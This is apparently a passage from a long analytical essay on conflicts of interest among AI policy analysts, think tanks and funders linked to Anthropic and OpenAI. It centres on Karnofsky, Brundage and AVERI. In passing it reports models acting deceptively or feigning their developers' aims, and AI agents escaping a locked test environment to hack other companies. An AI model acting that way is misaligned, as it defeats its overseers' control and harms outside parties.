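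The founders' money could greatly strengthen the first step of the critics' argument, though. Their pledge to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), and many employees will be able to sell or give away most of their shares from spring 2027. Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, has written that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. A commenter quoted by Transformer warned that critics could easily cast groups that accept such money as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". The founders can also withdraw their pledge (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), so hopeful recipients have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

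### Whether the money changes what analysts write

The think tanks all told Politico that donors do not influence their findings. RAND's spokesman cited strict guidelines, and a CSET spokesperson said it had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, said it takes no institutional positions. Levine called the idea that funders or grantees had financial motives "misguided".

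These answers address the charge of meddling, which is weaker than the charge of industrial selection, meaning influence through the choice of whom to fund. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document said that the programme which became the Horizon fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that it does not screen for belief in long-term risks, and Horizon's web page no longer contains the earlier wording. At the end of a hostile investigation, the Washington Examiner granted that CSET's donors had not necessarily dictated anyone's opinions and that donors often support people who already agree with them.

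If donors chose analysts for their existing views, that doesn't show that they did so because of Anthropic's interests. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety work before Anthropic existed, and a donor who had feared AI catastrophe for years would have chosen much the same analysts even if he had never bought shares in the company.

The charge of disguised advocacy best fits an episode involving Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND. In April 2023, the month of RAND's $5.5 million grant, he emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to a network of philanthropic groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final. That is a poor reason for keeping it from people who might have pointed out mistakes, when he had already shown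 it to about 40 people who help write laws. But Alstott wrote that it was "not a RAND report", so he wasn't presenting it as RAND's research, and nothing in the email connects the proposal to the grant except the month.

Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. "That is a conflict of interest," he said of the Horizon fellows. He is right by the National Academies' definition, which requires only a risk. Levine's denial of financial motives doesn't change that, nor does the statement from several Senate offices that elected members make the decisions. Stretton also described the fellows as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That was true in a literal sense of Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, but it doesn't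 describe the programme, which a philanthropist funded.

The accusation has since spread to journalists and campaigners. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, wrote that allies of Anthropic back organisations that issue warnings about AI, though the article uses "allies" loosely. The Tarbell Center, for example, pays the salaries of reporters who cover AI in other newsrooms, and NBC has disclosed that one of the centre's donors is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The centre's director told the Washington Examiner that donors have no editorial control (*Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*). The centre's policy also rules out money from companies that build frontier AI and from their employees. But Transformer, which Tarbell publishes, disclosed in its article on Anthropic's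 donors that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

### Matheny, Buchanan and the Biden administration

The Washington Examiner's investigation of April 2026 is the most detailed attempt to trace company ties into government. Matheny, the founder of CSET, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Citing documents obtained under freedom-of-information law, the Examiner reported that he brought in Ben Buchanan, a CSET researcher, to help develop AI policy. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Buchanan became one of the main architects of restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In early 2025 Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration asking it to keep them.

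Senator Ted Cruz had already argued in a series of letters in 2024 that large AI companies were shaping policy from the inside to advance "their own anti-competitive agenda", and he named Moskovitz.

The appointments, the funding of CSET and Anthropic's letter are all documented. Cruz inferred the connection between them, and the details give that inference little support. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked at the White House, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. When he and Matheny joined the White House, Anthropic was new and had only just raised its first large sum. Its letter came years later and doesn't show that the company helped create the policy it was supporting. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff.

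Chip controls are also a poor example of a rule that hurts small rivals. They deprive Chinese developers of hardware and American chipmakers of customers, but an American startup that competes with Anthropic gains about as much from them as Anthropic does.

There is better evidence that the think tanks had influence. In October 2023 Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He was also an Anthropic trustee by then. This supports the critics' third step, since people with ties did affect policy, but it doesn't show whether they would have given different advice without those ties.

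### Who would pay for the rules

The reasoning behind the fourth step is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If compulsory safety tests cost $5 million per model, a company with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a startup with $10 million would spend half its revenue on testing one model. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made the same point to Politico about licences, which only some companies could obtain. She said a licensing regime "concentrates existing monopolies". She did not favour deregulation, and wanted Congress to deal with bias, misinformation and privacy first. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise supports regulation but objects to letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

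Levine replied that the proposed rules would apply only to the most powerful models, so the costs would fall on rich companies and leave startups with an advantage. Whether he is right depends on how the law is written. The startup in the example would pay nothing under a law that covers only models above a high threshold of computing power, and California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported in 2025, has exemptions for startups. But Raji is right about a law that requires everyone to get a licence.

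Strict safety rules could still help Anthropic in one way even if they exempted every startup. Many startups build products on open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. If the rules made such models too risky or too expensive to release, those startups would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic. This is probably the critics' best economic argument. Amodei has said that careful rules can limit the leading companies without undermining competition or open-weight models, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*. He may be right, but he would profit if the rules did undermine them.

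Anthropic's record on licensing counts against the theory. In 2023 Alstott, Matheny and the CNAS researcher Paul Scharre all favoured licensing, as did Sam Altman at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners". This suggests that the analysts were not supporting licensing for Anthropic's benefit. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for followers of a movement that includes many AI safety donors, *What could be more topical on the EAF* includes the accusation that Anthropic lobbied "to kill and water down regulation". A company that expected to profit from strict rules would have little reason to weaken them, unless it was trying to keep the parts that hurt its competitors.

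Anthropic has since moved closer to the position that its critics describe. In late November 2026, Amodei asked Congress to impose his proposals on every frontier AI company, including outside testing and government power to block risky training. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Lowe Doescher, 2026) had already argued that the company cannot afford to lose an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

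Sacks has called the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in long queues (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, the queues would be bad for the country, but they would also give slower competitors time to catch up with Anthropic, which makes its money by releasing models before they do.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sacks asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. The question is fair, because a company that believed its next model was very dangerous ought not to wait for a law. But a company that slows down alone loses customers to competitors that don't. Sincere and cynical companies would therefore both ask for a rule that binds everybody, so outsiders can infer little about a company's motive from the request.

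### Whether the funded groups spare Anthropic

If the groups in Moskovitz's network existed to serve Anthropic, they and their donor would be expected to avoid attacking it. Yet on the day Anthropic went public, the Times quoted Moskovitz as saying that it "and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". A public statement is weak evidence of motive, but this one would be strange from someone trying to raise the share price. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

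But some of the harshest critics say they can't get the money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation fits a milder version of the capture theory, in which donors favour groups that want Anthropic regulated over groups that want it stopped. A funder would also refuse PauseAI US money if it simply thought the group ineffective. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

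The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is a harder case for the critics because it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It told Transformer that it had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) calls it Anthropic's favoured evaluator and places it in "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". The Foundation could have made more of METR's own interest in regulation. A law that forced companies to admit outside evaluators would create demand for METR's work, whatever its effect on Anthropic.

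### What the critics stand to gain

When Sacks first made his charge, Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out that he had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. A venture capitalist with money in startups has a reason to oppose rules that might burden them. Sacks was also a special government employee, so Section 208 applied to him. In 2025 the White House gave him ethics waivers that let him work on cryptocurrency and AI policy despite some of the investments he still held. By the standard he applies to Anthropic's allies, Sacks had a conflict of interest while in public office.

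His campaign also has a partisan side. He has called Anthropic a foe of the Trump administration, and Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported an organised effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, a news article from October 2025, said that a really sophisticated capture strategy would probably not make an enemy of the federal government. Anthropic's defenders have interests of their own too. The investor Reid Hoffman, one of the most prominent, belongs to a firm that has invested in the company (Fortune, 2025).

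Both sides of the debate over AI regulation now fund political campaigns. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety rules, and Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC, a political fund that can raise unlimited sums (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have supported Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against strict AI regulation. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity and that the company has given nothing to any super PAC. OpenAI is asking the public to separate the company from its president's donations, but Anthropic's critics are much less willing to separate Anthropic from a researcher whose think tank took a grant from one of its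 investors.

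## The view that company ties make analysts lenient

Other critics think many of the same analysts ask too little of AI companies. Safety advocates who want AI development slowed or stopped think an analyst who owns shares in an AI company, might work there, or has friends or a spouse there will settle for voluntary promises and weak rules. Critics on the left and in AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as discrimination and surveillance, think company ties keep attention off the companies' power.

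Writers from both camps published on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public. Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety work, had grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Jacob Davis described an "increasing coalescence" of Anthropic, effective altruism and the American national security establishment in Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026).

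An analyst could deserve both this criticism and the one about regulatory capture. For example, a law that made every developer publish a safety plan might burden a startup without slowing Anthropic down. But leniency is much harder to document, because it consists mostly of things that analysts did not propose.

### The tobacco comparison

In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, American tobacco companies took out a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to cooperate with the people who protect public health and created a council to fund independent research. By 1986 the council boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

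Much of this research was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people choosing the projects, often lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and looked for research that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. A scientist who took the money could report her results honestly and still help the industry, because she was not studying cigarettes.

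In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argue that technology companies' funding of universities can work in the same way. They searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for financial ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. "Any financial tie" in the table covers research grants, support during graduate study, and past jobs, including internships. The percentages exclude professors whose history the researchers could not establish.

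| Professors | Direct funding or awards | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure leaves out 16 professors who had published on AI ethics but gave too little information to classify. If none of them had a tie, the share would fall to 65%. Professors who wrote about ethics received direct funding at the same rate as AI professors in general, so there is no sign in these figures that companies singled out ethicists.

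A more serious limitation is that Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. They show that ties were common at four elite universities, and they infer the influence of those ties from research in other fields. They also say they cannot prove intent, because no lawsuit had forced technology companies to hand over internal documents as tobacco companies had to. They admit that their analogy between the two industries is imperfect, since most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. They say they chose it partly to provoke a negative gut reaction, but that reaction is not evidence about technology companies.

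Even so, the tobacco history explains how people could become lenient without being dishonest, which the critics of AI policy analysts need to explain. Google itself used the same reasoning when it questioned work by the Campaign for Accountability because the group had received money from Oracle, one of Google's opponents.

### The charge that analysts neglect corporate power

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a similar argument about AI safety in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022). She wrote that effective altruists were driving the AI research agenda and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. The following year, Politico described the network of AI advisers in Washington. The finance blog Naked Capitalism took the reporting as proof that the network wanted policies that favour Silicon Valley, in *"Effective Altruism"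 Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023). Opponents of regulation soon cited the same Politico article to argue that the network wanted to stifle Silicon Valley's startups.

Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, published several versions of the charge in autumn 2026. Richard Seymour argued in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* that insiders who warn of human extinction are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. He thought the warnings distracted people from damage that AI was already doing. Nick Couldry, in *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism*, blamed computing power that serves only the pursuit of profit.

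Davis's article is more specific about institutions. He read the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, looked at who sits on the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and found the head of the think tank CNAS among the trustees. He argues that the company's choice of trustees shows what it thinks humanity's interests are. Davis mainly criticizes Anthropic, but his argument also implies that if the people who run think tanks help to govern AI companies, their researchers may never ask whether a private company should have this much power.

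Some evidence counts against the claim about distraction. If talk of extinction were mainly a product of company ties, researchers without such ties should worry less. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent at 10% or higher. Abdalla and Abdalla's figures weaken this evidence a little, because many academics with no current affiliation have had company money at some point, but a past tie such as a student internship at Google is a poor explanation for the belief that AI might kill everyone.

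The left is also divided. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips told fellow socialists not to dismiss the dangers as hype. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to focusing only on superintelligence, because existing models already need governing. This milder complaint is easier to defend. Even a sincere analyst who spends her year on biological weapons has less time for monopoly or surveillance, and donors and companies may well prefer her choice of subject.

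### Why safety advocates distrust moderate proposals

Safety advocates start from a mismatch between what some analysts believe and what they recommend. An analyst who thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that AI ends in catastrophe might be expected to demand that companies stop developing it. If she asks for testing and voluntary commitments instead, advocates naturally look to her friends and finances for an explanation.

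A comment under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* plausibly explains how company ties could make a decent analyst lenient. The commenter wrote that people can measure so little about AI risk that it will seldom be obvious in any given case that survival is at stake, and that "even honorable humans tend to be vulnerable to rationalization amidst such ambiguity". An analyst who would rather not hurt her friends can nearly always find a respectable argument for the milder option.

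If-then commitments require a company to have safeguards ready before its model reaches a dangerous capability. Because they let development continue in the meantime, some people suspect that analysts who support them are being lenient toward the companies they have ties to. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers what someone might have written in 2020 as a reason to halt, such as a model that behaves deceptively or only pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close, so by that standard the companies should already have paused. Critics fear that people who depend on the companies will keep finding reasons to raise the threshold a little.

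### Holden Karnofsky's ties

This suspicion falls most often on Holden Karnofsky, who promoted if-then commitments at the Carnegie Endowment. His ties to AI companies go back to March 2017, when Open Philanthropy, where he was executive director, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. He joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the main benefit would be the partnership, which would give the funder a say in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

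At the bottom of the same page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano. Both men were OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, which had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable organisations largely on its technical advisers' views. The grant may have been a good idea, but an outsider would have had trouble telling how much the decision reflected Open Philanthropy's own judgement rather than OpenAI's.

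In August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such relationship disclosures and took down most of the old ones. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that some had intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees, and that its investigators must still declare relationships internally before a grant goes ahead.

Daniela Amodei became a vice-president at OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic and became its president. She and Karnofsky had married by then, and he left OpenAI's board in 2021. In February 2023 he announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, that his leave would begin in March. He planned to start by exploring safety standards that companies would initially enforce on themselves. A commenter called Ofer objected that companies could easily design self-regulation to look helpful and keep governments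 away, and that conflicts of interest would mostly act through "biases and self-deception", without any conscious decision to favour a company.

Karnofsky replied that his wife had pledged, though not in a legally binding way, to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares, but had pledged none of her OpenAI shares. He said he often disclosed the conflict at the start of meetings and might still decide that he could not work on standards at all. He also pointed out that AI company employees would be giving advice on standards, that their conflict was more direct than his, and that it would not be sensible to exclude them. This is true, but everyone at a meeting knows that an Anthropic employee is there to represent the company, whereas a visiting scholar at Carnegie sounds independent.

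In another forum comment, Karnofsky declined to state the size of the stake, which he thought readers did not need to know. The seven founders' pledges of 80% were worth $112 billion when Anthropic went public, so if they held equal stakes, each had shares worth about $20 billion and would keep about $4 billion after honouring the pledge. The shares were worth far less in 2023, but even after the pledge the household had a very large interest in Anthropic's success. The size of the stake seems relevant to a reader deciding how much to discount his advice.

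### The argument over what he recommended

Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) begins by disclosing his marriage and financial interests. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, at between 10% and 90% if companies soon built AI capable of this on their existing path. "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," he wrote. He wanted the worldwide pause to include the production of more AI chips.

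He then recommended something much weaker: responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to pause if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. He feared that a campaign for a full pause would produce a partial one. Researchers might move to countries without a ban, or a government might ban large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, so that progress jumped when the ban ended. Scaling policies could also win support from people who thought the risks were remote. He said these policies would not be enough and that regulation would be necessary, and should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves.

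Greg Colbourn, another forum user, replied that the first half of the post was very close to his own view, which made him wonder how much Karnofsky's conflicts of interest explained his support for scaling policies.

The question came up again when Karnofsky moved to Carnegie in April 2024. In a comment on *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Adam Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people in the world who stood to lose the most money from a pause, and asked whether he and his wife would sell shares. Karnofsky answered that the decision was his wife's, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that he could not claim impartiality in any case while married to Anthropic's president. The voting rights are a reasonable concern, since a buyer might use them less carefully. His last reason is weaker, because selling the shares would have removed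 several other reasons to want Anthropic to do well, even though the marriage would have remained a source of bias.

Karnofsky's main defence was that the things he advocated would "almost universally" lower the expected value of the shares, if they affected it at all. Whether this answers the charge depends on what his proposals are compared with. Suppose the shares are worth $100 with no new rules, $95 if companies adopt if-then commitments, and $40 under a long global pause. The commitments would cost his household $5, so he is right that he isn't promoting its wealth. But Scholl and Colbourn were comparing his proposals with the pause he said he preferred, and on that comparison the household is $55 better off. His defence therefore works well against the charge that he wanted regulation in order to enrich Anthropic, but much less well against the charge that he should have asked for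 more.

In Karnofsky's favour, a global pause was unlikely whatever he wrote, and many people with no shares also prefer a modest proposal that might pass to a drastic one that won't. He also favoured working with companies before Anthropic existed. The 2017 grant rested on the same idea, although by then he was already engaged to Amodei and living with her brother. Ambition may also have influenced him, since he had helped to develop if-then commitments in 2023 and people tend to want their own ideas to succeed.

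Karnofsky's Carnegie work is more cautious in tone than his forum posts. In the introduction to his September 2024 paper, he presented if-then commitments as a way to prepare for risks "without unnecessarily slowing the development of new technology", and did not mention that he would pause that development if it were up to him. He has said that he persistently tries to tell the people he deals with about this view. An official who met him would probably have heard it, but one who read only the introduction would have taken him for a moderate. The omission has an innocent explanation, since he was trying to describe a framework that people who disagreed with him could accept, but a critic would also expect it from someone who wanted to spare Anthropic.

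In the same paper, Karnofsky compared three companies' safety frameworks and noted that Google DeepMind's, unlike those of OpenAI and Anthropic, let the company decide case by case which safeguards went with which capability. He had disclosed household stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic but not in Google DeepMind. However, he supported the point with the framework's own text, and he also described Anthropic's threshold for weapons as less specific than the one he proposed. The passage therefore does not show whether he was biased.

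Carnegie published two more of Karnofsky's pieces in December 2024. The first, published on 10 December, discussed which capabilities should trigger the commitments (Karnofsky, 2024). *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), published on 16 December, favoured releasing risk-management practices early and improving them through use. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its scaling policy. Nothing public shows when he and the company began discussing the job.

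In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and Karnofsky publicly defended the change. He was an employee by then, so his defence is weak evidence of his judgement as an analyst. The change lends some support to Ofer's objection from three years earlier, and to Karnofsky's own statement that voluntary commitments were not enough, because a company can withdraw a promise that no government enforces.

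### Criticism and silence

Some people with ties to AI companies criticise those companies, which suggests that ties do not reliably make people lenient. Helen Toner criticised OpenAI in print while she sat on its board. Karnofsky, whose wife had OpenAI shares, wrote that even the products OpenAI had already released posed risks by adding to hype and speeding up the industry. Commenters on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher at Britain's AI Safety Institute, had shown during the board crisis that he was willing to disparage the company in public.

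Anthropic has also had critics with ties to it. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* called Anthropic's preference for starting with transparency laws "dangerously naive", given Amodei's own belief that powerful AI was one or two years away. Transformer published this criticism of Anthropic for wanting too little regulation even though its main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose chief donors had invested in Anthropic. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about AI. According to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, his warning turned a growing willingness to speak about the danger into "an avalanche". He testified to a New York City Council committee a few weeks later.

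These cases show that company ties don't always make analysts lenient, but they are consistent with a weaker claim, that analysts tend to go easier on a company while they have ties to it. Coxon and Irving had left the companies they criticised. Karnofsky's remark was about OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, and his household's closer tie was to Anthropic. Toner is the clearest exception, since she criticised the company while on its board, but Altman's reaction gave other directors a good reason not to do the same.

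The known cases of analysts staying silent mostly involve confidential information. Toner did not say publicly how OpenAI's board had learned of ChatGPT's launch until she had left the board. Karnofsky told forum readers that he could not freely share what he knew about OpenAI from having been a director or from being married to a former employee. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* raised the possibility that he had also signed a non-disparagement clause, but he had already said he had not. Keeping a confidence is different from being lenient toward a company, but either way readers lose the information and can't tell how much of it would have been damaging.

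When a reader took one of Karnofsky's comments to mean that his marriage was irrelevant, he apologised and said he had not meant to say that the conflict "isn't affecting my views". He objected only to people assuming that he must agree with Anthropic on a particular issue because of his wife, which he said had been wrong more than once.

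## The view that analysts with company ties are worth having

Defenders of analysts with company ties usually accept that these ties can bias people. They argue that governments would still lose more than they gained by excluding these analysts, because a few companies hold most of the knowledge about building, testing and releasing advanced models.

Suppose a company reports that its new model refused to help with a biological weapon in 98 of 100 tests. A legislator may find that reassuring. Someone who has run such tests will ask how hard the testers tried to get round the refusals, and whether they tested the version the company released. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public information rarely includes a test's exact conditions or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

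Outsiders can also be late to notice a change in the technology. People inside the leading companies realised that a model performs better with more computing power while it answers, and not only during training. Public analysis of what this meant for policy had only recently begun in earnest by October 2024, according to Brundage in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. A law that identifies dangerous models by their training alone could miss a model that becomes dangerous when it uses more computing power to answer. But this example only partly supports the case for analysts with company ties, because the people who knew first were company staff, whose employers restrict what they publish.

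Former staff have more freedom. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of "rewriting" the history of its 2019 launch of GPT-2 (Nolan, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, 2025). He had worked there at the time, so he could compare the company's account with his own memory. The Hill reported on a June 2024 letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called themselves "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable to the public". They added that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and six signed anonymously.

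Defenders also worry that excluding analysts with company ties would leave too few experts. Few people understand both the technology and how to govern it, and AI companies often hire those who do. Kahn (2026) noted this about auditors in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Many experts also hold equity in the companies. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding them all from audits could leave too few qualified people, and suggest that a recent employee could do a narrow technical job on an audit that somebody else leads. A ban on analysts with ties would not keep company lobbyists away from legislators, but it would remove some of the people best able to contradict them.

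Few critics ask for a complete ban on analysts with company ties. Adam Scholl asked Karnofsky about selling shares, and Tim Stretton wanted congressional fellows to stay off issues in which their funder has an interest. The value of analysts' expertise doesn't resolve either concern. It is a good reason to accept past jobs but a poor reason to accept equity, because an analyst who learned how a company tests its models by working there would know just as much after selling her shares.

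### Why Miles Brundage left OpenAI

Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, where he later advised its executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. He left in October 2024 to work on AI policy at a nonprofit, and concluded in his farewell post that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready.

He left partly because he could not publish on all the subjects he cared about. He thought it reasonable for a company to review what its staff publish, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but the limits had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that it is hard to judge an organisation fairly from inside it, and that outsiders were right to question policy ideas from industry because of financial conflicts of interest. He was sure his own work had contained some bias. And he had already told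 OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do.

Defenders can point to Brundage, who learned the business at OpenAI and then took what he knew to the public. But he had to leave to do it, and he agreed with critics about the bias. Company ties are easiest to defend in former employees and hardest to defend in current ones. Brundage thought that some policy research was better done outside the companies, and that warnings about rapid progress sounded like hype when they came from inside.

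He expected to lose access to some information but did not think this would matter much, because he saw no large gap between the companies' internal models and those the public could use. If so, outsiders in 2024 needed insiders less than defenders of company ties suggest, at least for judging what models could do. This is now harder to argue. Analysts outside Anthropic had to guess what its unreleased Claude Mythos model could do until April 2026, when, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company revealed that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.

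Brundage's dealings with OpenAI continued after he left. He thanked Sam Altman and Jason Kwon, among many others, for comments on drafts of his farewell post. This was natural for someone who still worked there, but it matters when reading his account of the company. OpenAI also offered his next project money, early access to models, and API credits, which pay for using its models through a programming interface. It promised not to review the resulting work before publication. Brundage had not yet decided whether to accept, because the offers might "compromise the reality and/or perception of independence".

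### What AVERI does and who pays for it

The project became the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that Brundage co-founded in 2025 and launched publicly in January 2026. It wants independent auditors to check the safety and security claims of every leading AI company, using information the companies do not publish. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it would run some pilot audits but work mostly on standards, tools and policy. He also advises RAND and the research group Epoch AI and belongs to a CNAS forum on AI governance, according to IFP's *Miles Brundage*, so several other institutions can also draw on his experience at OpenAI.

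That experience probably influenced AVERI's main recommendation, to audit whole companies and not just their models. A model can do damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Axios reported. An auditor who looked only at OpenAI's public products would have had no reason to examine that environment. The Trump administration's AI task force, whose officials have met OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies, has set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

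AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, out of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. It accepts API credits but no cash from companies that build frontier models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Brundage said Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered credits. The credits are useful for research on models, but AVERI could lose them if it annoys the companies.

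AVERI takes money from current and former employees of AI companies as long as they are not executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may well be right about their motives, though the Tarbell Center refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. AVERI's other donors include Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that would use audits to check compliance with its own standards. Two of the insurer's staff helped write the auditing paper. None of AVERI's institutional donors provides a majority of its money, and it names them, so readers can take these interests into account.

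They can't do the same for any OpenAI shares Brundage may hold. He discussed funding and independence at some length in both posts, but didn't mention in either whether he owned equity in the company. He and his co-authors recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in a company they audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. Brundage is not auditing OpenAI, so the recommendation does not formally apply to him. But he is proposing rules that could cost OpenAI money or reassure its customers, and one sentence in either post would have told readers whether he stood to gain or lose from them.

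### Experts on company boards

Defenders also argue for letting analysts join company boards. An outside director can question executives, see internal documents and vote to dismiss the chief executive, as Helen Toner did at OpenAI. If analysts turned down these seats, investors and business executives would probably fill them.

According to AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, opponents of the restructuring plan feared the public would lose the directors' duty to the nonprofit's purpose, as well as OpenAI's promise of a board with an independent majority and limits on directors' financial stakes. These protections only work if some capable people without shares are willing to serve.

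However, directors can't check what executives don't tell them. Toner's board, for example, learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The argument also supports putting an expert on the board more than it supports letting her keep publishing about the company. A director who stopped writing about OpenAI could still vote on the board, and the public would lose only her papers on the company.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

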